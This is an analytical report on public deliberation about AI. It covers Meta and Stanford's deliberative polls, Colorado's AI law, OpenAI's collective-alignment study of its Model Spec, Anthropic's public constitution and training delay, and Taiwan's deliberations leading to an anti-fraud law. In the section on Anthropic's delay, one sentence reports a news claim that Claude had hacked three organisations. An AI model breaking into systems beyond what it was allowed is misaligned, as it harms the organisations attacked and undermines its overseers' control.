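Answering a questionnaire twice can itself change people's opinions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied Meta's 2023 poll and an earlier one on the metaverse, its virtual worlds. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together, though their members had discussed nothing. Among those who deliberated, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. Without a control group, an organiser could easily have credited deliberation with a consensus that a second questionnaire would have produced anyway.

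Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the order of people's ratings changed. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If their second ratings are 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order. If their second ratings are 6, 5 and 4, they are just as close together, but their order has reversed. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who swap, so it is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. It was lower among participants than in the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in the metaverse poll and 93 per cent in the chatbot poll. Deliberation therefore seems to make people reconsider more than a repeat survey does, though τ doesn't measure whether they reconsidered well.

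Dropout weakens the comparison between participants and the control group. Only 39 per cent of those invited in 2023 took part to the end, while 74 per cent of the control group answered the second survey. People who agree to give up a weekend may also be more willing to change their minds. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in the two groups completed the second survey in the Indian part of Meta's 2024 poll.

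In 2023, the organisers sent the second survey to invited people only if they had attended. If they had also surveyed the invited people who stayed away, they could have compared everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, as researchers do in medical trials. The measured effect would have been smaller, because a 10-point effect on the 39 per cent who attended would average about 4 points across everyone invited. But differences between the people who attended and those who stayed away could not have explained it.

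The control group also cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds. Its members get no briefing, hear no experts and join no discussions, so the briefing alone might have had much the same effect. Organisers could test this by adding a third group that only reads the briefing.

Transcripts give some evidence that discussion affects opinions. Goyal and colleagues analysed 116 small groups from a 2021 poll at American colleges and universities, using a language model to classify 6,232 statements. When more people in a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, even among members who said nothing on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers gave better justifications, but not when they raised new points. However, the study did not assign arguments at random, so people may have argued for a proposal because their group was already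 moving towards it.

### A poll on Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed its Consumer AI Act in 2024 to regulate systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. In October 2025, before the Act had taken effect, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on its proposals, with control groups of 273 and 67, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use predictive AI. The lab's summary doesn't show which proposals gained or lost support, as the lab left the results to a separate report.

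The Colorado group was too small to measure opinion in the state precisely. Even if its members were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national group. If 60 per cent of them backed a proposal, support among all Coloradans could be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Estimates of how opinion changed between the two surveys are more precise, because they compare each person's second answer with their first.

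The poll was timely because Colorado's politicians were still arguing about the law. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that one attempt to amend it had failed for lack of support, and that two rival bills had stalled over who should be liable for harm. Legislators then postponed the Act until June 2026. In the same month as the poll, Governor Jared Polis convened a working group that met privately. The group eventually agreed unanimously on a new framework, according to StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework*.

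Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to begin, so it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026)). The new law drops the category of "high-risk" AI (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). It requires transparency and documentation when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

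Under the new law, people can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, have a human reconsider a decision. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue companies that violate their rights.

There is no public sign that Colorado's lawmakers cited the poll, and the rewrite of the law has other explanations. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the working group's negotiations, a federal lawsuit against the Act and a presidential order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Parts of the new law may well match what participants wanted, but consumer advocates and businesses were negotiating over the same provisions.

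The lab did reach two members of Congress from California, who attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that it helped to host in Washington in December 2025. The Hoover Institution, which also hosted the symposium, doesn't mention the Colorado poll in its account of the event.

### AI agents and AI glasses

In November 2025, the lab held an industry-wide forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash took part, and 503 people in the United States and India deliberated. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing. Some of them also answered participants' questions.

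Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and that they didn't want agents to infer their culture from their location or language.

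Neither summary gives percentages for these findings, so readers can't tell which opinions shifted most, or whether a few people or most of them became more open to risky uses. To decide whether an agent may send money, a company like PayPal needs to know how many customers would still refuse with every safeguard in place.

In their statements, the companies also named no product or policy that changed because of the forum. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests the results supported what Cohere was already doing. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider scope, but Meta had not added it to its list of forums by June 2026.

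More detailed figures are available from a poll on AI glasses and other wearable devices, which Meta organised with the lab in the same month. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the answers of 319 Americans before and after deliberating. These were among the largest shifts, along with one that was not statistically significant:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after | Change in average rating |
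|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% | +1.30 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses at work or school | 26.8% | 17.4% | 56.9% | 72.5% | −1.13 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% | −1.04 |
| Glasses should always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% | −0.76 |
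| Governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% | +0.20 |

Looking at support alone can mislead. In the last row, support for government rules rose by seven points after deliberation, but the share with no opinion fell by about the same amount, and the average rating barely changed. Many of the new supporters may have had no view before, rather than having changed their minds about regulation. For glasses that record by themselves, support hardly changed, but opposition rose by 18 points.

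These figures also show the participants' own changes, without subtracting the control group's. So does the lab's table on whether people think AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share who thought so rose by 1 to 12 points in all ten national groups that deliberated between 2023 and 2025. Among Americans it rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in 2023, and from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 American group therefore began almost 12 points lower than the 2023 group, and even after deliberating it was less positive than the 2023 group had been at the start.

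An improvement in participants' views of AI doesn't mean that the briefing was slanted, even if the company behind the event sells AI and has an interest in people liking it more. Some participants may have tried a chatbot for the first time. During the 2023 poll, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent. Their views could have improved because they found a chatbot useful, regardless of what they heard in the discussion.

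### What Meta did with earlier forums

Meta has used deliberative polls on AI for longer than any other company, so its earlier forums are the best place to look for the consequences of such polls. Meta traces its programme to a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation. It followed this with a poll of more than 6,000 people in 32 countries on bullying and harassment in the metaverse. Meta says the metaverse poll played "a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that uses automatic speech detection, to people who build public virtual worlds.

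The company's account of the 2023 chatbot poll became more confident over time. In Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), published six months after the event, its teams were still reviewing findings that could "help plan for future work". By March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with helping to shape some of the most fundamental choices in the design of its AI products. It gives three examples:

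- The findings guided features that tell users about AI activity, such as notifications.
- They informed the company's approach to what chatbots remember. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations, provided that users know about it.
- They helped a team of designers and product experts to choose a more neutral experience as the starting setting for AI agents.

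The memory example is the easiest to check against events. Meta began adding memory to its assistant at the end of 2024, about a year after participants had approved the idea. But Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) states that the company wanted to make its assistant one of the most personalised, so it would probably have added memory anyway. The forum may have had more effect on the notices and controls that came with it.

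The neutral setting is better evidence, because Meta identifies a particular choice and the kind of team that made it. But the account is Meta's own and leaves out what the team would otherwise have chosen. An earlier design with a less neutral setting, and a dated note explaining the change, would make the claim much stronger. None of the three examples involves Meta abandoning something profitable because participants disliked it.

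The 2024 forum involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users have control and know what is happening. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries supports "a vision for personalized AI", but names no resulting change to a product.

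After that forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acts on the results, and the lab planned calls to tell past participants how Meta had responded (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). These commitments are useful because participants are well placed to notice when a company misreports what they wanted. Rose, who helped build the programme while at Meta, writes that many early attempts to involve the public in AI policy were seen as "nice to have" and easily kept separate from core governance. He doesn't say whether Meta's forums were among them.

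### Choosing a future or adjusting a product

Participants in the 2023 poll considered which principles should guide how chatbots deal with people. Some of the 38 proposals were about basic questions, such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. Participants could reject a whole use of AI, including one that might make money for Meta.

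The questions in later polls assumed more. The first guiding question in 2024 was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. The lab and Meta described the change as a deliberate move from broad principles to particular trade-offs. One question for the wearables poll was how expectations of privacy will change as the devices become more common.

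In that poll, participants rated the same three ways of controlling what AI glasses record, first for the present and then for a time ten years away when many people wear them. Their answers were similar, with 85.5 per cent supporting control by the user now and 82.6 per cent in ten years. Participants could say who should set the rules for glasses in public, but the organisers had already chosen the future scenario, and the question didn't cover whether participants wanted so many people to wear them.

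The industry-wide forum came somewhat closer, because one of its guiding questions was where people see the most value in AI agents. Companies could use the answers to decide what to build first. However, most of the published findings concern the conditions under which people would accept agents. The Collective Intelligence Project joined the forum as a partner. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* asks what "leeway and limits" agents should have. It also acknowledges that companies are already making many of these decisions by deploying agents.

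The companies mostly asked people how to adjust products that they already sold or planned to sell. Whether an agent needs permission before it spends money affects millions of people, and a company can act on the answer within weeks. But such questions concern the direction of AI only in a narrow sense. Nobody asked participants whether the money for AI glasses would do more good in medical research, and participants had no way to add the question themselves. In Switzerland, by contrast, assembly members came up with a label for human work that no organiser had proposed.

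The main fault is the choice of proposals, since a deliberative poll can include any question that people can answer with a number. UKRI's directors could recruit people by writing to random addresses and ask them to rate several futures for 2036, such as earlier cancer diagnosis, shorter waits for treatment or a larger AI industry. Participants would then divide a fixed budget among tools, trials and staff training, before and after hearing how each future could go wrong. One option should be to spend the money on something other than AI. The directors could first ask a small assembly to draft the list of futures, to avoid leaving out an outcome that matters to patients.

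## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with public input

Meta asked people to rate proposals, whereas OpenAI asked people to judge a chatbot's answers and used their judgements to revise the rules it writes for its models. OpenAI publishes those rules, so outsiders can check whether they include a change that participants wanted.

### From rankings to proposed rules

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, including when to refuse a request and how to discuss politics. In 2025 the company compared it with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

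Each participant saw between five and 20 invented prompts, not the Model Spec itself. The prompts covered subjects on which people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Each prompt came with four answers. OpenAI had generated three to reflect different opinions, and its model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers and explained their ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

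Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same four answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing pairs of answers, random guessing would agree about half the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

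The 80 per cent figure may overstate how much people agreed with the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the model's ability to predict what people like. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the answers again without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the original result would be weak evidence that people agreed with the rules.

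OpenAI used two methods to turn the biggest disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes. The ranking model then applied the revised rules, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The second method wouldn't work with a million participants, because no researcher could read all their responses.

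OpenAI surveyed participants rather than having them deliberate together. They worked alone, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody saw the criteria others had written. OpenAI's staff then deliberated over the proposals, and the company acknowledges that better studies would give participants more time to deliberate.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it turned down

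In that review, staff weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. They separated clarifications, where participants wanted something the principles already implied, from changes to the principles.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The last column of the table shows what happened to each change in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

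| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | Rules in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | New wording included |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Still prohibited |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Still restricted |

The earlier rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new rule allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to content about any politician, party or campaign. One of its examples is a speech on why a named candidate is the best choice in an election.

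This is better evidence of influence than Meta's accounts of its forums, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new, and OpenAI attributes the change to the study. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had also said that earlier pilot studies, again with about 1,000 people, informed some modifications. But the change to the political rule is small, and it counts as a clarification because the old wording already allowed most of what the new wording allows.

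Participants wanted tailored political content, which the same rule covers. OpenAI refused, so public input made the rule clearer without reversing it. In the October version, the rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI had said in August that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot may give him general arguments for the other candidate but not arguments designed for someone like him, because anybody could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone ranking four answers to the father's request would probably think about what would help him, not about a campaign sending a million such messages.

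OpenAI admits that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing trade-offs. They could support erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A deliberative poll could have explained those risks in the briefing and then asked participants again. If most still wanted tailored political content, OpenAI would have had to explain why it disagreed with an informed public, which is harder than disagreeing with people who hadn't heard the objection.

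Participants also never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them as their own. Asking them seems to have been feasible, since Hitzig and colleagues later brought back 685 of the original participants, along with 297 new people, to rank new answers. This tested whether the criteria from the first study predicted which answers people would prefer. The answer that scored higher on those criteria won a little over 60 per cent of the comparisons.

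The follow-up work also shows that a summary can easily leave out a disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues published all the usable criteria and a shorter list with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither request is on the short list, so a company that trained a model on that list alone would not learn that participants had disagreed about religion. The researchers warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

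Participants wanted OpenAI to allow erotica for adults, but if the company later does so, that won't show that they influenced the decision. According to OwnYourAI, the proposal agreed with a position the company already held. OpenAI had deferred the change because it wanted more research and product work first.

Changing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes rules for how it expects its models to behave within about three months, and that training can lag behind. OpenAI has since published a set of tests that compare its models with the Model Spec. It could check whether participants changed what users get by giving models from before and after August 2025 the same requests for political speeches.

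### Anthropic's public constitution

Two years before OpenAI's study, Anthropic let members of the public write principles for training a model. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, Anthropic's name for the principles behind Claude. Democracy Technologies reported that the first results from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants appeared less than a week after Anthropic's announcement in October 2023.

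In constitutional training, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and developers use those choices to train it further. So the model must be able to use each principle to choose between two answers.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain how they got such principles from the public. American participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with support across the opinion groups that Polis found, then merged duplicates and rewrote the statements as instructions. For example, a wish for AI to be accessible to disabled people became an instruction to choose the answer most accessible to them.

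About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized balanced information and accessibility more, and more often described what AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age, disability and religion. The two did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model tended to reframe questions on contentious subjects positively instead of refusing to answer.

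Because the researchers had a second model for comparison, they had good reason to attribute these differences to the public's principles. OpenAI has not published a similar comparison for its rule on political content. But Anthropic built the model based on the public's principles for research, and the participants had no say in whether Claude's users would ever get it.

At least one principle from the public exercise reached Claude's users. In 2024 Anthropic added respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited the exercise. In January 2026 it replaced its list of short principles with a long document that explains the reasons for them, so it is hard to trace any single principle from the old list. Anthropic still asks Claude in the new constitution to give balanced information on political questions, much as the public did in 2023, but the company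 had its own reasons to want a chatbot that people of all parties trust. When it published the document, it said it had received feedback from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* concludes from the work with Anthropic and OpenAI that "democracy can do a good job deciding how to govern AI." The Anthropic experiment supports the narrower conclusion that ordinary people can write principles that a lab can use to train a model without making it less capable. The participants did not govern AI, because Anthropic decided what to do with their work.

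### Why companies consult the public

Google and Meta have also commissioned deliberative projects. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines these alongside projects commissioned by OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers what each company wanted from its project, how it designed the deliberation and what came of it, and compares the projects with the broader aims of deliberative democracy.

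A project can achieve a company's purpose and still do little for democracy. OpenAI's study gave the company the guidance it wanted on how its chatbot should behave by default, but it gave people no say in whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model.

OpenAI argues for consulting people because more capable models won't make value judgements unnecessary. A more capable model can solve a mathematical problem without detailed rules because the problem has a right answer, but people disagree about what it means for a chatbot to be "helpful and safe". If "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, OpenAI argues, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make all the decisions. It also points out that default settings strongly influence what users get.

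Rose, speaking for Meta, told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real" and that the company's products could only benefit from more diverse and democratic views. A company can keep this promise of better products without giving up any control.

These are good reasons to consult people, but they don't settle who decides afterwards. At OpenAI, staff from across the company approve the final changes to the Model Spec. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that deliberation may change how companies make decisions about their models but doesn't significantly change the balance of power between users, the public and the platforms. OpenAI's treatment of tailored political content fits that description, since participants had no way to appeal.

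*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) objects more strongly to a company that writes its constitution alone, because the company is asking the public to trust it with political choices it makes on everyone's behalf. The essay proposes combining constitutional training with public deliberation. Anthropic's 2023 exercise did this in part, because members of the public proposed the principles and voted on them. But the company controlled what happened before and after, including which model to release.

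Other critics doubt that companies are asking the public for the right thing. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) draws on conversations with teams that received OpenAI's grants. Most were happy with the programme, and OpenAI left them alone once it had funded them. But the paper's researchers had not yet heard OpenAI explain clearly how it would align its models with the public's values. The paper also questions six assumptions behind the programme: that participation should work at a large scale, concern a single model, take one form, extract people's values, produce consensus and involve a representative group.

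OpenAI's 2025 study kept several of these assumptions. The researchers concentrated on preferences that participants shared and updated one set of default rules for everyone. That approach suits a question such as whether a chatbot may write a campaign speech, but it suits others less well. If a hospital wanted to know how a chatbot should talk to deaf patients, for example, it would learn more from 30 deaf patients than from 1,000 people chosen to resemble the population. OpenAI has suggested that it might offer several sets of defaults in future, each reflecting different values.

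### A decision about pace

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time to strengthen security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human values and intentions, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WSOC-TV. He added that no specific incident had led to the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

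Neither the story nor KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions public deliberation. They describe other pressures. KTVU lists incidents from the preceding months, including Anthropic's discovery that Claude had hacked three organisations. The evaluator METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

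Employees at both companies also spoke up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic cited a letter in which employees and senior leaders called for more coordination on pace. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU. It is still unclear how much each of these influenced Anthropic's delay, but employees and evaluators at least had access to the people making the decision.

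Amodei had argued in September that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, but there is no sign that such deliberation helped bring about this delay.

The six-week delay changed Anthropic's plans, but it may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and rival laboratories haven't agreed to wait.

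The estimate is a forecast, and it covers only when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Six weeks of security work could prevent someone from stealing the model, which would be valuable even if those capabilities arrived almost as soon. Still, the estimate is a reason not to judge a deliberation only by whether it changed a decision. If an assembly had asked for this delay and got it, researchers could fairly have credited the assembly with influence, though the delay might have postponed dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

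The delay is also relevant to the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, so it doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it is hard to argue that they punished it.

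Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that earlier temporary changes of pace were only a first step. He wanted predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Public deliberation would fit more easily into such a system, because organisers would know months ahead when a company would decide.

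### How far public input has reached

Public input has so far influenced decisions about how a finished product should behave. It helped clarify OpenAI's rule on political content and gave Anthropic a principle on disability rights. Meta credits its forums with shaping notices and default settings, and Anthropic took new research questions from its 80,508 interviews with Claude users. A company can easily make any of these changes and reverse them later. None of these companies has reported letting the public influence whether it trains a model, how fast it works or when it releases the model.

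Companies' reluctance to share power probably explains part of this, but the decisions also require different knowledge. Anyone can read two answers about a universal basic income and say which is better, but to judge whether a laboratory is ready for its next training run, people would need evidence about its security and its models' behaviour. The company keeps some of that evidence secret for good reasons.

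Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. They describe Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums as initial steps. By their standard, the pace of training is a better subject for public deliberation than a chatbot's tone, though deliberation about it is harder to organise.

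Anthropic could have involved the public in the decision it faces in January, for example by asking how much risk people would accept in return for earlier medical advances. But six weeks is too short to set up an assembly, so a laboratory that wanted public advice on pace would need an existing panel.

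## What governments did with deliberation on AI

A government that listens to the people deliberating can change more than an AI lab that consults its users, because laws bind every company. Taiwan is the best-known example. Audrey Tang, who ran the programme as minister of digital affairs, says it started with hopes for AI and then moved on to its dangers.

In remarks published on SayIt, Tang says that asking people how they feel about AI governance gets vague answers. So the ministry first held an "ideathon", a contest in which people portrayed their ideal life alongside AI in 2040. It then asked what immediate concerns stood in the way of that future, and most people settled on online fraud, deepfakes, fake people and manipulation of the public. Elsewhere, Tang says that Taiwan began requiring identity checks for all online advertisers "in response to this civic deliberation".

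If both statements are right, Taiwan is the clearest case of people setting out their hopes, naming the obstacles and changing a national law. Ministry records show that the contests, the deliberation and the law all happened, but not in what order. Other pressures also explain much of the law.

### The contests about 2040

The ministry held three contests while Tang's programme was taking shape. The first, "2040 Plurality", opened in October 2022. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Inaugural Ideathon Begins*, it invited imaginary news stories and prototypes from 2040, with the metaverse and 6G mobile networks in mind. AI was not the theme, and entries closed a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

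The 2023 contest, on diversity and inclusion, drew over 2,000 entries. More than half the entrants used generative AI to make their entries, but many of the winning entries addressed inclusive technology and the environment, and only some addressed AI (PR Newswire's *Winners Announced at the 2023 Ideathon Hosted by Taiwan* (2023)).

Only the third contest asked people to imagine living with AI. It ran from 29 March to 15 July 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The 3rd Ideathon Awards Ceremony Showcases a Vision for Extended Intelligence*. It opened six days after the deliberation that Tang credits with the law. Its 3,215 entries dealt largely with disaster rescue, care for the elderly, the sea and food production. The ministry planned to pass the winning projects to other departments for reference.

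A looser version of Tang's sequence took place in 2023. That May the ministry partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project on a series of "alignment assemblies", with the stated aim that everyone should help determine the direction of AI. It then put questions about generative AI on Polis, where 403 people cast 8,591 votes. Of the 145 people who voted on the most popular statement, 95 per cent agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources.

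Workshops followed in Taipei and Tainan, with 95 participants in all. They opened with a short play in which an office worker enters an AI-made picture in a photography competition and schoolchildren use a face-swapping program to mock a classmate. Participants discussed the benefits and risks of AI in the morning and policies for living with it in the afternoon.

Most participants had entered the contests and volunteered for the workshops, and the rest were invited experts. Many had therefore pictured 2040 before they discussed what could go wrong with AI, though not necessarily a 2040 shaped by AI. Over 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists work first among the main concerns, particularly whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI frees. Telling true information from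 false comes second, followed by the effects on thinking and creativity, and fraud is not among the main concerns. Participants also helped shape the next contest, for instance by discussing whether entries made with AI should compete separately, so in that respect the discussion of risks came before the next contest's visions.

Tang says that the Polis discussion and the workshops produced a "constitutional" document for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. If so, this use of public input resembles Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. The workshops' organisers were more cautious than Tang about policy. They wrote that they could not guarantee the discussions would affect it, and that only practice could show whether they did.

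### A poll by text message

Tang links the law to a deliberative poll held on 23 March 2024. Participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means that people can tell where information comes from and whether it is true. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the poll for the ministry with James Fishkin's lab at Stanford.

The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, or about 0.9 per cent. They selected participants by gender, age and region. The format was much the same as in Meta's polls, but the event took only one afternoon. 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten, and 436 completed both surveys. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who worked in the digital industry.

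The participants weren't representative by occupation, although Tang describes them as statistically representative in gender, occupation and place of residence. The organisers wanted about half the group to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, in line with the Taiwanese workforce, but the share was 93 per cent. About 88 per cent had at least a college degree. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which doesn't correct for either imbalance. People without a degree, or without a computer at work, may well see online deception differently.

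These are some of the results from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Platforms should detect whether content was made with AI | 86% | 89% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 87% | 86% |
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 89% | 85% |
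| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 90% | 86% |
| AI systems that break the standards should stop running until reviewed and corrected | 90% | 84% |
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83% | 56% |

Support for most forms of regulation fell slightly, and the smallest changes may be due to chance. The ministry reports no control group, but the 27-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms is too large to dismiss. Participants had probably heard an objection during the deliberation that they hadn't considered before.

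The ministry learned little about fines from the discussion that an ordinary opinion poll would not have shown, because nine in ten people already wanted them before the event began. The organisers' first question was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. It did not force a choice, and about 85 per cent of participants gave the main responsibility to each.

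The share of participants who saw a positive effect of AI on daily life rose by 9 points to 77 per cent, and the share who saw a negative effect rose by 19 points to 35 per cent. Trust in the ministry that had commissioned the event rose by 9 points to 68 per cent.

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four questions on the agenda, none of which was about fraudulent advertising. But the outcomes reported in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* include a request for platforms to verify content so that "false and fraudulent information" doesn't spread. Participants also leaned towards giving every user a unique but anonymous digital identity, which falls short of requiring advertisers to prove who they are.

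### From the poll to the advertising law

The legislature passed an anti-fraud act on 12 July 2024 (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). The bill required large platforms to verify and disclose the identity of anyone who advertises on them (ECCT, 2024, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*). Platforms that leave a fraudulent advertisement up for more than 24 hours after an official notice risk a fine of up to NT$25 million, or about US$780,000 (Shan, 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*). Advertisements containing deepfake images of people must carry a disclosure.

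The ministry's report on the poll makes a weaker claim than Tang does. It says the results "correspond" to the Cabinet's draft of the act, although one of its headings refers to legislation based on public feedback. Liu's (2024) case record, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, lists changes in participants' knowledge and attitudes as impacts of the poll, but no policy change.

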